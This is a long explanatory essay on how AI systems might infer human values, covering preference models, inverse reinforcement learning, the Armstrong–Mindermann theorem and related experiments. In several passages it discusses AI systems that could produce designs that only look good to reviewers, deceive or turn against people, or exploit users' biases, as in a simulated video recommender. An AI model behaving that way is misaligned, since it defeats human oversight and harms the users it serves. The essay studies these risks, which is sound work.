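Using the formula also requires a substantive assumption about people, that everything they choose between can be placed on a single scale. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case and multiply to 9 to 1, so the formula predicts that 90% prefer A to C. Real groups may not fit this pattern. Suppose one third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The formula fits these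 preferences best when all three answers get the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling many people's comparisons does not produce a neutral "human preference". The resulting score depends partly on who the raters were and how the developers sampled their comparisons, so the method implicitly determines whose preferences count. The survey says the same of direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

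The inferred scores also depend on assumptions about mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. Under this assumption, random answers contribute 5 of the 75 percentage points for A. The other 70 come from the 90% of answers that reflect the scores, so A's probability under the formula must be $0.70/0.90\approx 0.78$. The gap inferred from the same votes is therefore $\ln 3.5\approx 1.25$ instead of 1.10.

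The same model of a chooser extends well beyond comparisons. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed that many kinds of human behaviour can serve as evidence about a reward function if they are treated as approximately rational choices. If someone switches off a robot, it can infer that they could have left it running and preferred it to do nothing over whatever it was about to do. Someone who demonstrates a task has implicitly chosen that demonstration over every other one they could have given. To interpret a new kind of feedback, one has to specify the person's options and the robot behaviour that corresponds to each. A robot that gets the options wrong may draw the wrong conclusion. For example, if a visitor doesn't know where the off switch is, their failure to press it isn't evidence of whether they like what the robot is doing.

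Jeon and colleagues include a number, $\beta$, for how rational the person is, and multiply every score by it. From the 75% vote we can then infer only that $\beta$ times the gap is 1.10, so the gap is 1.10 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.55 if $\beta$ is 2. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) found that overestimating $\beta$ is especially harmful, which makes sense because the system then treats people's mistakes as deliberate choices. It also found that a noisy chooser with a suitable $\beta$ could approximate many known human biases, so even this crude model of people can work fairly well.

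These models attribute little agency to a rater, who has scores and a tendency to choose the higher one, but no beliefs. The formula therefore can't distinguish a rater who wants a confident answer from one who wants a true answer and wrongly believes the confident one is true. A model that included the rater's beliefs could at least represent both explanations. The example of the confident tone is therefore a reason to want a richer model of people rather than to distrust such models.

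Two recent papers extend reward models in other ways but keep the Bradley–Terry formula. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate score function for each user, which avoids pooling people who disagree. *VRM* (2026) computes scores from hidden variables, some inferred from the prompt and others from both the prompt and the response. These variables might help a model capture what makes a response good, but the data doesn't identify the rater, so the model can't be used to infer what a particular rater believed.

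### Copying human judgement

Another approach is for the system to copy people. An assistant that orders Ruth's lunch could predict what she would order and order that. It wouldn't need scores for curry or waiting, or any account of her reasons.

A system can learn values by copying how people judge rather than what they do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that language models will learn the reasoning behind human moral judgements by imitating human text. In Constitutional AI, a model also criticises and revises its own answers, and developers train it on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubted that imitation or self-criticism would make language models reason reliably. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that doubt carries less weight. But they also pointed out that without a theory of good moral reasoning,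 we can check a system's reasoning only against human judgements, which are often mistaken, and this remains a problem however well the model imitates people.

Imitation stops helping when the system needs to do better than the person. Suppose the canteen opens a second curry counter with no queue, and the assistant has this information but Ruth doesn't. A faithful copy of Ruth would still order soup on most busy days. To work out that it should order the curry, the assistant needs the information that she was avoiding the queue. It has to separate what she wanted from how she tried to get it, which copying had seemed to make unnecessary.

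A defender of imitation could have the assistant predict what Ruth would order if somebody told her about the new counter. This is a good answer because an accurate copy of Ruth would respond to new information much as she does. It works less well when the system knows things that nobody could quickly explain to her. People also can't demonstrate some tasks. Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons partly because people can't easily show a robot with many joints and a very nonhuman body how to move.

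Paul Christiano has proposed extending imitation through iterated distillation and amplification. A person works on problems with the help of AI systems, a new system learns to imitate the person together with those helpers, and the new system becomes a helper in the next round. After enough rounds, the system might solve problems that no unaided person could. In a 2021 discussion with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said he thought the system should copy a method for breaking problems into parts, and that the proposal would work almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced the people. If so, the personal wants of the people it imitated would hardly matter.

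Joe Collman, an audience member, objected that those wants could matter a great deal. Suppose the system imitates someone who cares deeply about the world, and a user asks whether they like bananas. With so much computing power available, that person might ignore the question and explain how to save lives instead. Shah replied that one should choose someone who is trying to do what the user wants. That seems right, but then the person being imitated has to work out what the user wants, and so does any system that copies them well, even if its design leaves out desires.

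It may even make them harder to find. Steiner has described Codex, an OpenAI system trained to predict computer code, as having in a sense learned human values for code, but he thought those values were inseparably mixed with people's biases, habits and rules of thumb. A programmer who wanted Codex to keep the values and drop the habits would need a way to tell them apart.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles rather than aim to satisfy people's preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, health or beauty, which don't always settle a choice. For example, someone choosing between staying in a democracy where they risk severe poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom may prefer neither option without being indifferent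 between them. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a score, and two scores are either equal or one is higher.

Preferences also change. Someone may take up an art and come to love it, or get used to a bad situation and stop wanting to leave. An assistant that serves a person for years has to decide which of their preferences count. If it serves only the current ones, it may change them in ways the person wouldn't have wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function is often good enough for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. They don't think a reward function can guide an assistant across someone's whole life.

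Using a different reward function for each context doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a system gets 5 points for each recipe it finds and 1 for each tax question it answers. If it tries to maximise its total, it has a reason to steer the user from tax questions to recipes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing the system to have no preference between different sequences of contexts, so that it does whatever the user asks as well as it can without trying to influence what they ask for. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

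They also argue that developers already train systems to follow norms, even when they talk about preferences. A rater who compares two curry recipes is usually answering a question like "Which response follows the instructions better?", and can answer honestly even if they hate curry. On this reading, the 75% vote is evidence about a standard for good answers, and the score gap of 1.10 doesn't measure what the raters want for themselves. This reading also makes it easier to say what went wrong with the confident answer. The standard required accuracy and the raters misjudged whether the answer met it, though the training data would be just as misleading as before.

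Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person values, help them think through hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and sometimes put their deeper values ahead of an immediate request. It might refuse to help them harm someone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate and agree on the detailed standards. Negotiating would let people address their disagreements openly, though they might not reach agreement.

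An assistant can follow some norms, such as keeping to a word limit or refusing to reveal a stranger's address, with little or no knowledge of what the user intends. But judging whether an action is helpful, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say, involves estimating the goals of the person being helped. They expect assistants to learn each user's preferences, and suggest using structured models of human decision-making to do so. They argue against making the satisfaction of preferences an AI system's aim, but their argument still allows the system to model preferences. If Ruth asks for a meeting at noon, an assistant can schedule it without modelling her, but to warn her that she'll miss lunch, it needs to know that she would mind.

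Norms reduce how much a system has to infer. A librarian can help a reader find a book on tax law without knowing what the reader wants out of life. Models of Ruth that differ on how much she hates queues will probably interpret "find me a quick lunch" the same way. An assistant that stays within its role can often avoid the cases where those models conflict. But if Ruth asks on Monday for help giving up curry and orders curry on Tuesday, the assistant has to decide which request reflects her deeper values. Even if it follows a norm of respecting those values, it still has to find out what they are.

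### Modelling people as little as possible

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) also gives a safety argument for keeping models of people out of AI systems, which doesn't depend on whether desires are real. Their main example is an AI system that designs a city's transit network. Before building anything, people test the system on invented cities and check whether its designs look good. If the system knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. But a system that also has a detailed model of what people approve of may have produced a design that merely looks good to them.

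A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20% of the system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then about 69% of approved designs are good. If the system learns to make bad designs so persuasive that reviewers approve 90% of those too, only 20% of approved designs are good, the same share as without review.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a system's objective, it would be better for that objective to concern puzzles than human preferences. And a system that models people well is already close to one that can manipulate them. But they acknowledged that it would be hard to avoid modelling people. A transit network is for human passengers, so even describing the task of designing one reveals something about them. Systems that have no information about people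 may also be much less useful.

By the time Garrabrant discussed the subject with Shah in 2021, he thought oversight was the strongest reason to avoid modelling humans. He thought that, with enough work, people might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about humans. He was much more pessimistic about telling whether a system thinking about humans meant to help or manipulate them. He therefore wanted researchers to look into systems that did powerful scientific work without modelling people, though he thought such systems had only a small chance of being enough to save the world.

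Shah answered that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether its training uses human feedback. A system trained by people to do physics needn't learn much about them, while one that does marketing will have to. Garrabrant pointed out that overseers often judge how a system reached its answer as well as the answer, and that those judgements contain a lot of information about the overseers. Shah accepted this and said he had begun the conversation with a stronger view. But he was more optimistic about oversight than Garrabrant, and thought plans that relied on human feedback were far more likely to work.

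The 2019 post predicted that an AI system trained on human text and video would be more likely to develop models of people than one trained in a virtual world. Today's leading assistants learn from huge amounts of human text, so avoiding models of people is largely unrealistic for them. It is more realistic for specialised scientific systems such as Shah's example, AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins.

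He thought that avoiding human models would become more dangerous as such systems grew more capable. A scientific system only somewhat smarter than people might be safe because it knew too little about them to deceive them. A vastly more intelligent one might seek resources, learn about people very quickly on its own, and turn against them without having learned to help them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever, because people would eventually have to get human values into the future.

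## Can behaviour alone show what a person wants?

Systems that learn what people want from their choices rely on some assumption about how wants lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without such an assumption, no amount of watching someone is enough to work out both what the person wants and how those wants lead to choices. Even correct predictions of what the person would do in every situation wouldn't be enough on their own to determine what the person wanted.

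### Three readings of a cake eater

Suppose Nina picks cake over salad in 8 of 10 meals. If she is noisily rational in the Boltzmann sense, her chance of picking cake depends on $d$, the amount by which cake's score exceeds salad's:

$$\frac{e^{d}}{1+e^{d}}=0.8,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\ln 4\approx 1.39.$$

On this reading, she likes cake better. But suppose she is noisily *anti*-rational and picks each dish with a probability proportional to the exponential of minus its score. She then tends to take the dish she wants less, and 80% cake implies that cake scores 1.39 below salad. Or she may have a fixed habit of taking cake 80% of the time, whatever she wants. Her meals would then be compatible with any difference between the scores, including none.

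| Planner | Cake's score minus salad's | Chance of cake | Probability of these ten meals, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | +1.39 | 80% | 0.0067 |
| Noisily anti-rational | −1.39 | 80% | 0.0067 |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 80% | 0.0067 |

The last column is $0.8^8\times 0.2^2$ in every row. Observing another ten thousand meals wouldn't separate the three readings, because they make the same prediction about every meal. Adding pie to the menu wouldn't help either, because any scores that explain Nina's choices if she is noisily rational would, with their signs reversed, explain them equally well if she is noisily anti-rational.

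An assistant that accepts the first reading will always bring Nina cake, one that accepts the second will always bring her salad, and one that accepts the third has no reason to prefer either. Nothing in the record of ten meals makes the second reading absurd. Most people would still dismiss it, and they would almost certainly be right, but they would do so because they already believe that people who keep choosing cake usually like it.

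### Why every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem generalizes this point. They suppose that an AI system already has perfect knowledge of a person's policy $\pi$ and of the environment, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. The system then looks for a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R)=\pi$. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner satisfies this equation.

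An observed policy $\pi$ doesn't rule out any reward function, because the planner could be the rule "whatever the reward function is, return $\pi$". Nor does it rule out any planner capable of producing $\pi$, since by definition some reward function makes that planner do so.

This is worse than the familiar ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Adding ten points to every dish changes none of Ruth's lunches, but this is harmless because the ranking stays the same. When choices are made over time, more reward functions fit the same behaviour. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour fixes the reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential", even when we know the planner, the discount rate and how the environment works. For example, we could add five points whenever Nina enters a café and subtract five whenever she leaves. If she doesn't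 discount the future and always leaves eventually, the extra points cancel out and she behaves as before.

Researchers can manage these two ambiguities by fixing a baseline for the scores or observing the person in several environments. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, a learned reward function will carry over to new ones even if the data don't fully determine it. But this assumes we know the planner. Even if we observed Nina in more cafés, we couldn't tell whether she was rational or anti-rational in all of them.

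An algorithm that assumes a person is planning will usually produce an answer even if the assumption is false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy giving every option some chance can be explained as noisily rational under some reward function, which need not be the person's own. If Nina chooses purely out of habit, such an algorithm will still assign cake a value 1.39 points above salad for her. A good fit will not reveal the problem either. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that if a model leaves out something relevant, the learned reward may also reflect people's beliefs and constraints, as with Ruth's mistaken belief about the queue.

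An assistant that has no idea which planner is right can't rule out a large loss by choosing cautiously. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, and the assistant brings Nina cake with probability $q$ and salad otherwise. If cake is worth 1 to her and salad −1, she loses $2(1-q)$ points on average compared with always getting her favourite. If the values are swapped, she loses $2q$. One of these losses is always at least 1, which is half the worst possible loss, so the assistant's best guarantee is to toss a coin and lose 1 on average in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that generalises this result by showing that, whatever a system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

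Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. But their result concerns only inference, and doesn't settle whether there is a fact about what Nina wants.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve to data, since infinitely many curves pass through the same points. They usually prefer the simplest one. One might expect the same preference to rule out explanations in which Nina keeps choosing what she hates.

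Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their proof uses policies without randomness, so suppose that Nina always takes whichever dish is at the front of the counter, and that cake was at the front on eight days out of ten. Suppose also that people who know her well would say she'd like to eat more salad but reaches for whatever is nearest. Three much cruder explanations fit her behaviour equally well:

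- **A greedy planner.** This planner, $p_g$, always takes the action with the highest immediate score. We pair it with a reward function, $R_\pi$, that gives 1 to whatever Nina does in each situation and 0 to everything else. She is then perfectly rational and wants the dish at the front.
- **Its exact opposite.** The planner $-p_g$ always takes the action with the lowest immediate score, and we reverse the reward function to $-R_\pi$. Nina now hates the dish at the front and unfailingly takes it.
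- **An indifferent planner.** The planner $p_\pi$ returns Nina's policy whatever the reward function is, and we pair it with a reward of zero for everything. She wants nothing and just does what she does.

These explanations are called degenerate because each puts all the information about Nina into one half of the pair and leaves almost nothing in the other. They are also about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be. From any pair that fits, a short program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. And from the policy, another short program can build any of the three degenerate pairs. If $K$ stands for complexity and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the lengths of the two short programs, then for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits,

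$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\le K(\pi)+c_2\le K(p,R)+c_1+c_2.$$

Suppose the shortest program for Nina's behaviour takes a million bits and the two short programs take 100 bits each. The degenerate pairs then take at most 1,000,100 bits, while the explanation her friends would give takes at least 999,900. A preference for simplicity can therefore favour her friends' explanation by at most 200 bits, and it may well favour the degenerate pairs instead.

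We also can't use simplicity to determine whether Nina likes or hates a thing. Whatever the sensible pair $(p,R)$ is, we can reverse both halves to get $(-p,-R)$, where $-p$ plans as $p$ would if the reward function's sign were reversed. The two reversals cancel out, so the new pair produces the same behaviour, and its description is longer by little more than two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how far each of Nina's choices falls short of what she wants, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate explanations need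 none of this detail, because they assume that Nina's choices are either free of mistakes or completely mistaken.

Which explanation seems sensible also depends on who is explaining. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which answers to certain gambling puzzles are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a particular way of dividing someone's behaviour into wants and mistakes contains information about whoever divided it, beyond anything in the behaviour. The conjecture is plausible, but even if it is false, the reversed pair is still a problem.

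### How far the simplicity result reaches

The result depends on what counts as a short program. One could invent a programming language in which the sensible pair is written "0" and every other pair takes a billion digits. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as applying a planner or reversing a sign take little code, though "reasonable" has no settled definition.

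Small differences in length can matter a lot, because a common way of preferring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If reversing both signs took ten bits, the reversed pair would start out about a thousand times less likely. But that advantage depends on the language the explanations are written in. If the language's basic instruction were "minimise", the rational planner would need the extra bits instead. Choosing a language because it favours rational planners therefore adds an assumption about people, though probably a good one.

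Penalising explanations that take a long time to run would not rule out the indifferent planner, which takes no longer than Nina's policy itself. The penalty could count against the greedy planner, which has to check the policy once for every available action. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that this planner can also be made fast if it can read the reward function's program and detect that it is just Nina's policy. Limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair does not help either, because each degenerate pair already has one very simple half.

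The result is less secure for the methods engineers use in practice. Rohin Shah, introducing a forum post in which Armstrong explains the result, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the complexity penalties used in machine learning. He thought the proof suggested that those penalties would also be insufficient.

Simplicity might still help, because the shortest program for Nina's behaviour could happen to combine a list of wants with a rule for acting on them. The indifferent planner would then contain that list, and we could look for it there. The theorem doesn't exclude this, but we would need a way to recognise a list of wants and to tell it from the same list with its signs reversed.

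### Assumptions that people already make

People often agree about what another person wants, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions concern how to settle conflicts within a person, for instance by giving moral values more weight than tastes, or how to idealise what the person wants, perhaps by removing unconscious prejudices.

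People disagree about how many such assumptions a system needs. In the comments on the forum post, one reader described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. He thought this one example was enough to rule out the interpretation that he always does what he wants least, and that a few obvious constraints like it would rule out most of the harmful reward functions. Armstrong agreed that the few absurd interpretations in his post are easy to reject. But he thought that a vast number of wrong reward functions would remain, many simpler than the right one, and that adding enough examples to exclude them would amount to writing out the right one by hand.

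The reader then proposed scoring each pair by how well it predicted behaviour, how highly its reward function rated things people did over things they avoided, and how simple it was. Another commenter had worried that such requirements would pick out simple goals that are merely useful for achieving many other goals. Another worry was that the constraints might be false. Suppose we require a system to assume that people are better than random at getting what they want, but human activity is making a dystopia more likely for reasons nobody understands. The system might conclude that people want the dystopia.

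The reader seems right that we need to assume very little to dismiss the anti-rational Nina. The theorem gives no reason to hesitate, because it proves that some assumption is necessary but not how many would be enough. Armstrong's doubts apply more to a system that has to get all of somebody's values right than to one that orders lunch.

### Evidence beyond behaviour

The policy in the theorem covers everything a person does, including what they say. If Nina tells us that she prefers salad, we learn more about her policy, but any reward function is still compatible with her remark, given a suitable planner. Her testimony helps in practice because we assume that people usually try to tell the truth about their preferences. The theorem still applies, but the assumption that Nina is probably being honest is far easier to defend than a complete theory of her biases.

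Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her full house loses only if Bob holds the two cards he needs for four tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same action.

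If we could see the procedure Alice follows, we might be able to tell whether she wants to win or lose. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is below one half. But this works only if the part of the procedure labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. Nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain this way, so we would have to interpret them first.

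Even knowing an agent's full decision procedure may not show what it wants. Armstrong describes a simple agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a third button, X, after which it presses a second button instead. Pressing X again switches it back. We could say that the agent always wanted to press the first button and that X overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery might. We could also say that it always wanted to press the second and that X frees it from an irksome obligation. A third reading is that X changes what it enjoys. One commenter replied that, for a real creature, biology could decide the question by showing whether pressing X damages it. That evidence would be useful, but using it requires an assumption linking damage to mistakes.

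The button example has a practical counterpart in advertising. When people buy something after seeing a manipulative advert, a naive system may infer that they really like the product. The system can infer that the advert manipulated them only if it assumes they still want what they wanted before they saw it.

### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) supplied some of the missing assumptions by listing particular ways people go wrong. Its model allows a person to have false beliefs and to discount the future *hyperbolically*, which means dividing the value of an outcome $d$ days away by $1+kd$. With $k=1$, \$100 now is worth 100 and \$110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the \$100. But \$100 in 30 days is worth about 3.23 and \$110 in 31 days about 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the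 \$110, then switches to the \$100 when the 30 days are up.

A *naive* person doesn't foresee this change, while a *sophisticated* one does and plans around it. Evans and colleagues illustrated the difference with walks across a small grid containing a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. The naive walker takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Someone who simply preferred doughnuts would probably have gone to the other branch, which was closer to the start. The sophisticated walker takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnuts.

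Given a walk, the model gives more weight to combinations of wants, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random error that make the walk more likely. In one test, the same walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once, by the long route. The model assigned a 59% probability to the walker preferring the café. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café walk only as a random error.

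Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 subjects had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations that the walker had given in to temptation on the short route or avoided it on the long one. In the second, subjects had no background and explained the walks in their own words, 31 for one walk and 40 for the other. They often suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, or had set out for the noodle shop and found it closed. The model's three leading explanations for each walk matched the subjects', with false beliefs and plain preferences ahead of temptation.

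In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the three walks with two visits to the doughnut shop, and 27 of them (54%) inferred that the walker preferred the café. This is too close to an even split to show that people in general lean towards the café. But it suggests that many people don't just count choices, since counting would have favoured doughnuts by two to one.

The experiments show that the model's assumptions resemble ours in a simple and familiar setting, but not that those assumptions are true. In the model, the walker's "preference" is what they would choose if they didn't discount the future. Someone else could say that the desire for a doughnut at the shop door is equally the walker's own, and no route the walker took could prove them wrong. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs some standard other than human judgement.

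If we do know how somebody is irrational, their irrationality can even help us learn what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with two prizes to choose from. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so the move doesn't show which prize they want. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the bigger one.

### Learning the biases from data

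Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one might have a system learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people in 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that held positive or negative rewards. The twelve simulated people were one perfect planner, five with biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or a weakness for nearby temptations, and a noisy version of each of these six.

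A neural network served as the planner, taking in a map and a reward function and producing a policy. In both methods they tried, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments, and each method added a further assumption. In one, the system was given the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, learned the planner from those, and used it to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other, the system was given no rewards, but its planner started close to optimal and then adapted to the person's behaviour while the system learned the rewards.

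Each method's score was the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner earned by pursuing the rewards the method had inferred. A second test measured how well each method predicted the person's moves after the walls were rearranged. The results below are for the person who planned perfectly, and the ranges cover two ways of training the planner and rewards together.

| Method | Share of maximum reward | Moves predicted correctly |
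|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.2 to 88.5% | 62.8 to 63.6% |
| Learn both, with no such start | −4.2 to 2.6% | 63.0 to 72.4% |

The last row is a practical example of what the theorem shows is possible. Without the assumption that the person was close to optimal, the system predicted moves at least about as well as the other methods, and clearly better in one version, but the rewards it inferred were worthless. Shah told Daniel Filan in an interview that pursuing a random reward function should score about zero, since the rewards in these grids were fairly symmetric around zero.

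Averaged over all twelve simulated people, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. Learning the planner from known rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum reward, and learning the planner and the rewards together from a near-optimal start earned 85 to 86%. Assuming Boltzmann rationality earned 79.7%, and assuming optimality earned 67.0%. But the neural network planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning algorithm, the result for the simulated person who planned perfectly rose from about 87% to 98.1%.

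The exact algorithm also did well with the biased people, earning 87.5 to 98.9%, as long as their choices contained no noise. With an unbiased but noisy person, it earned only 8.7%. In these grids, being wrong about whether people make random errors reduced earnings much more than being wrong about their biases. This may partly reflect the task, because someone who reaches the best square by a foolish route still reveals where it is.

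The experiments involved no real people, and the assumptions may be hard to satisfy outside a simulation. People probably have different biases in different tasks. We also rarely know exactly what somebody wants, although Filan pointed out that experimenters can get close by paying people in lottery tickets. Anyone who wants to win should value two tickets twice as much as one. Shah told Filan that he had come to see more merit in the Boltzmann model, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one. But the model treats mistakes as random, so it considers a long run of the same mistake unlikely and tends to infer that the person wanted the bad result.

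Learning about people's biases also carries a risk, because a system can exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommendation system that tried to get 150 users to watch videos to the end. Each video had five features that appealed to users' preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that exploited their irrationalities. A system that knew both fully got users to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4. When a system always chose the video a user would most enjoy, users finished only 46%, but their average score was about +3. The harm follows from the system's goal of getting videos watched, but the simulation illustrates why Gorman and Armstrong would rather have systems learn directly what people want than learn their biases first and deduce their wants from behaviour.

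### People who are still finding out what they like

All these methods treat the person's way of choosing as fixed. But if Nina has only just discovered the café, her two salads may have been experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked what an observer can infer about someone who is still learning what they like, when the observer sees the person's choices but not how much they enjoyed each one.

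They considered two kinds of learner. A *no-regret* learner's average shortfall per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero over time. A Boltzmann learner chooses noisily according to their current estimate of how good each option is, and these estimates approach the truth over time.

If the person is a no-regret learner, the observer can find out what they like best. In the simplest setting, the observer only has to guess that the last dish Nina chose is worth 1 and every other dish is worth 0. Compared with always choosing the best dish, someone who followed this guess would lose at most one point more in total than Nina does. When the best action depends on the situation, the observer can use a similar rule and make one guess for each situation.

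But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee learning anything more from a no-regret learner. Suppose Nina orders cake every day from the start. She has no regret if cake is worth 1 to her and salad 0, or if both are worth a half. The observer sees the same orders either way, so in at least one case its estimate of these values will stay wrong by a fixed amount, however long it watches. This matters when circumstances change. If the café runs out of cake, an assistant that has learned only Nina's favourite can't tell whether salad would do just as well or whether she would rather go home.

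Mistakes make the Boltzmann learner more informative, because an observer can count how often the person has chosen each option and work backwards to the scores. If Nina's choices settle at 80% cake and we know how noisy she is, we get the same gap of 1.39 as before. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the person learns fast enough and keeps choosing every option often enough. They also proved a version for choices with later consequences, which gives more weight to situations the person visits often. They conjecture that an observer can also match the learner's eventual choice probabilities with a total error that grows only slowly.

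The favourable result assumes that the learner ends up with accurate estimates of how good everything is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that people with limited reasoning may never reach such estimates. If Nina settles into a false belief that salad will make her ill, the method will correctly recover the scores behind her choices but wrongly treat them as what she would want if her beliefs were accurate.

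## Do systems that predict people represent their desires?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about an observer who sees only what a person does. Researchers studying an AI system that predicts people have more evidence, because they can record and change the system's internal activity. They can therefore ask whether the system represents anyone's desires without first settling whether people really have any.

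### Four grades of evidence

Suppose an assistant predicts Ruth's lunches well. Researchers could look for four grades of evidence that it represents her as wanting curry.

| Grade | What researchers would find |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The assistant correctly predicts what Ruth will have for lunch. |
| Reading | From the activity inside the assistant, they can tell whether Ruth is after curry or soup. |
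| Altering | When they change that activity from curry to soup, the assistant predicts that she will ask for soup, walk to the soup counter and send colleagues to fetch it. |
| Transfer | When the curry counter moves to another building, the assistant predicts that she will follow it. |

Successful prediction by itself doesn't favour any of the four positions, since a long list of Ruth's habits might be enough to predict what she does. But if a system predicted people very well, and researchers with good tools found nothing in it that worked like a desire, that would support the view that an AI system can learn to act on human values without modelling desires.

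If researchers could read Ruth's goal from the assistant's internal activity, that would be slight evidence that good models of people represent them as agents. Researchers usually try this with a probe, a small classifier trained to guess some fact from the numbers inside a neural network. But a probe can succeed by using information that plays a different role in the network. If the assistant stores the fact that the curry counter has no queue today, a probe can use that fact to predict that Ruth is probably heading for curry, even if nothing in the assistant represents curry as her goal.

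Altering the activity is a much better test. If one change redirects everything the assistant predicts about Ruth's lunch, from her words to her emails, then whatever the researchers changed functions as a want. That would strongly favour treating people as agents, at least as a practical way to predict them. It would also show that the assistant differs from Steiner's model in which no separate part represents wants. But Steiner could still hold that wants are relative to a model, and say that the researchers had found which model the assistant uses.

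Transfer distinguishes a goal from a habit. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts a definition of agency from Kenton and colleagues, counts something as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions affected the world differently. An assistant that sees Ruth this way will predict that she changes her route when the counter moves. But so would a perfect particle simulation, which has no component that represents desires. Transfer is therefore most convincing when combined with altering. The change that made the assistant predict soup in the old canteen should also make it predict soup in the new building.

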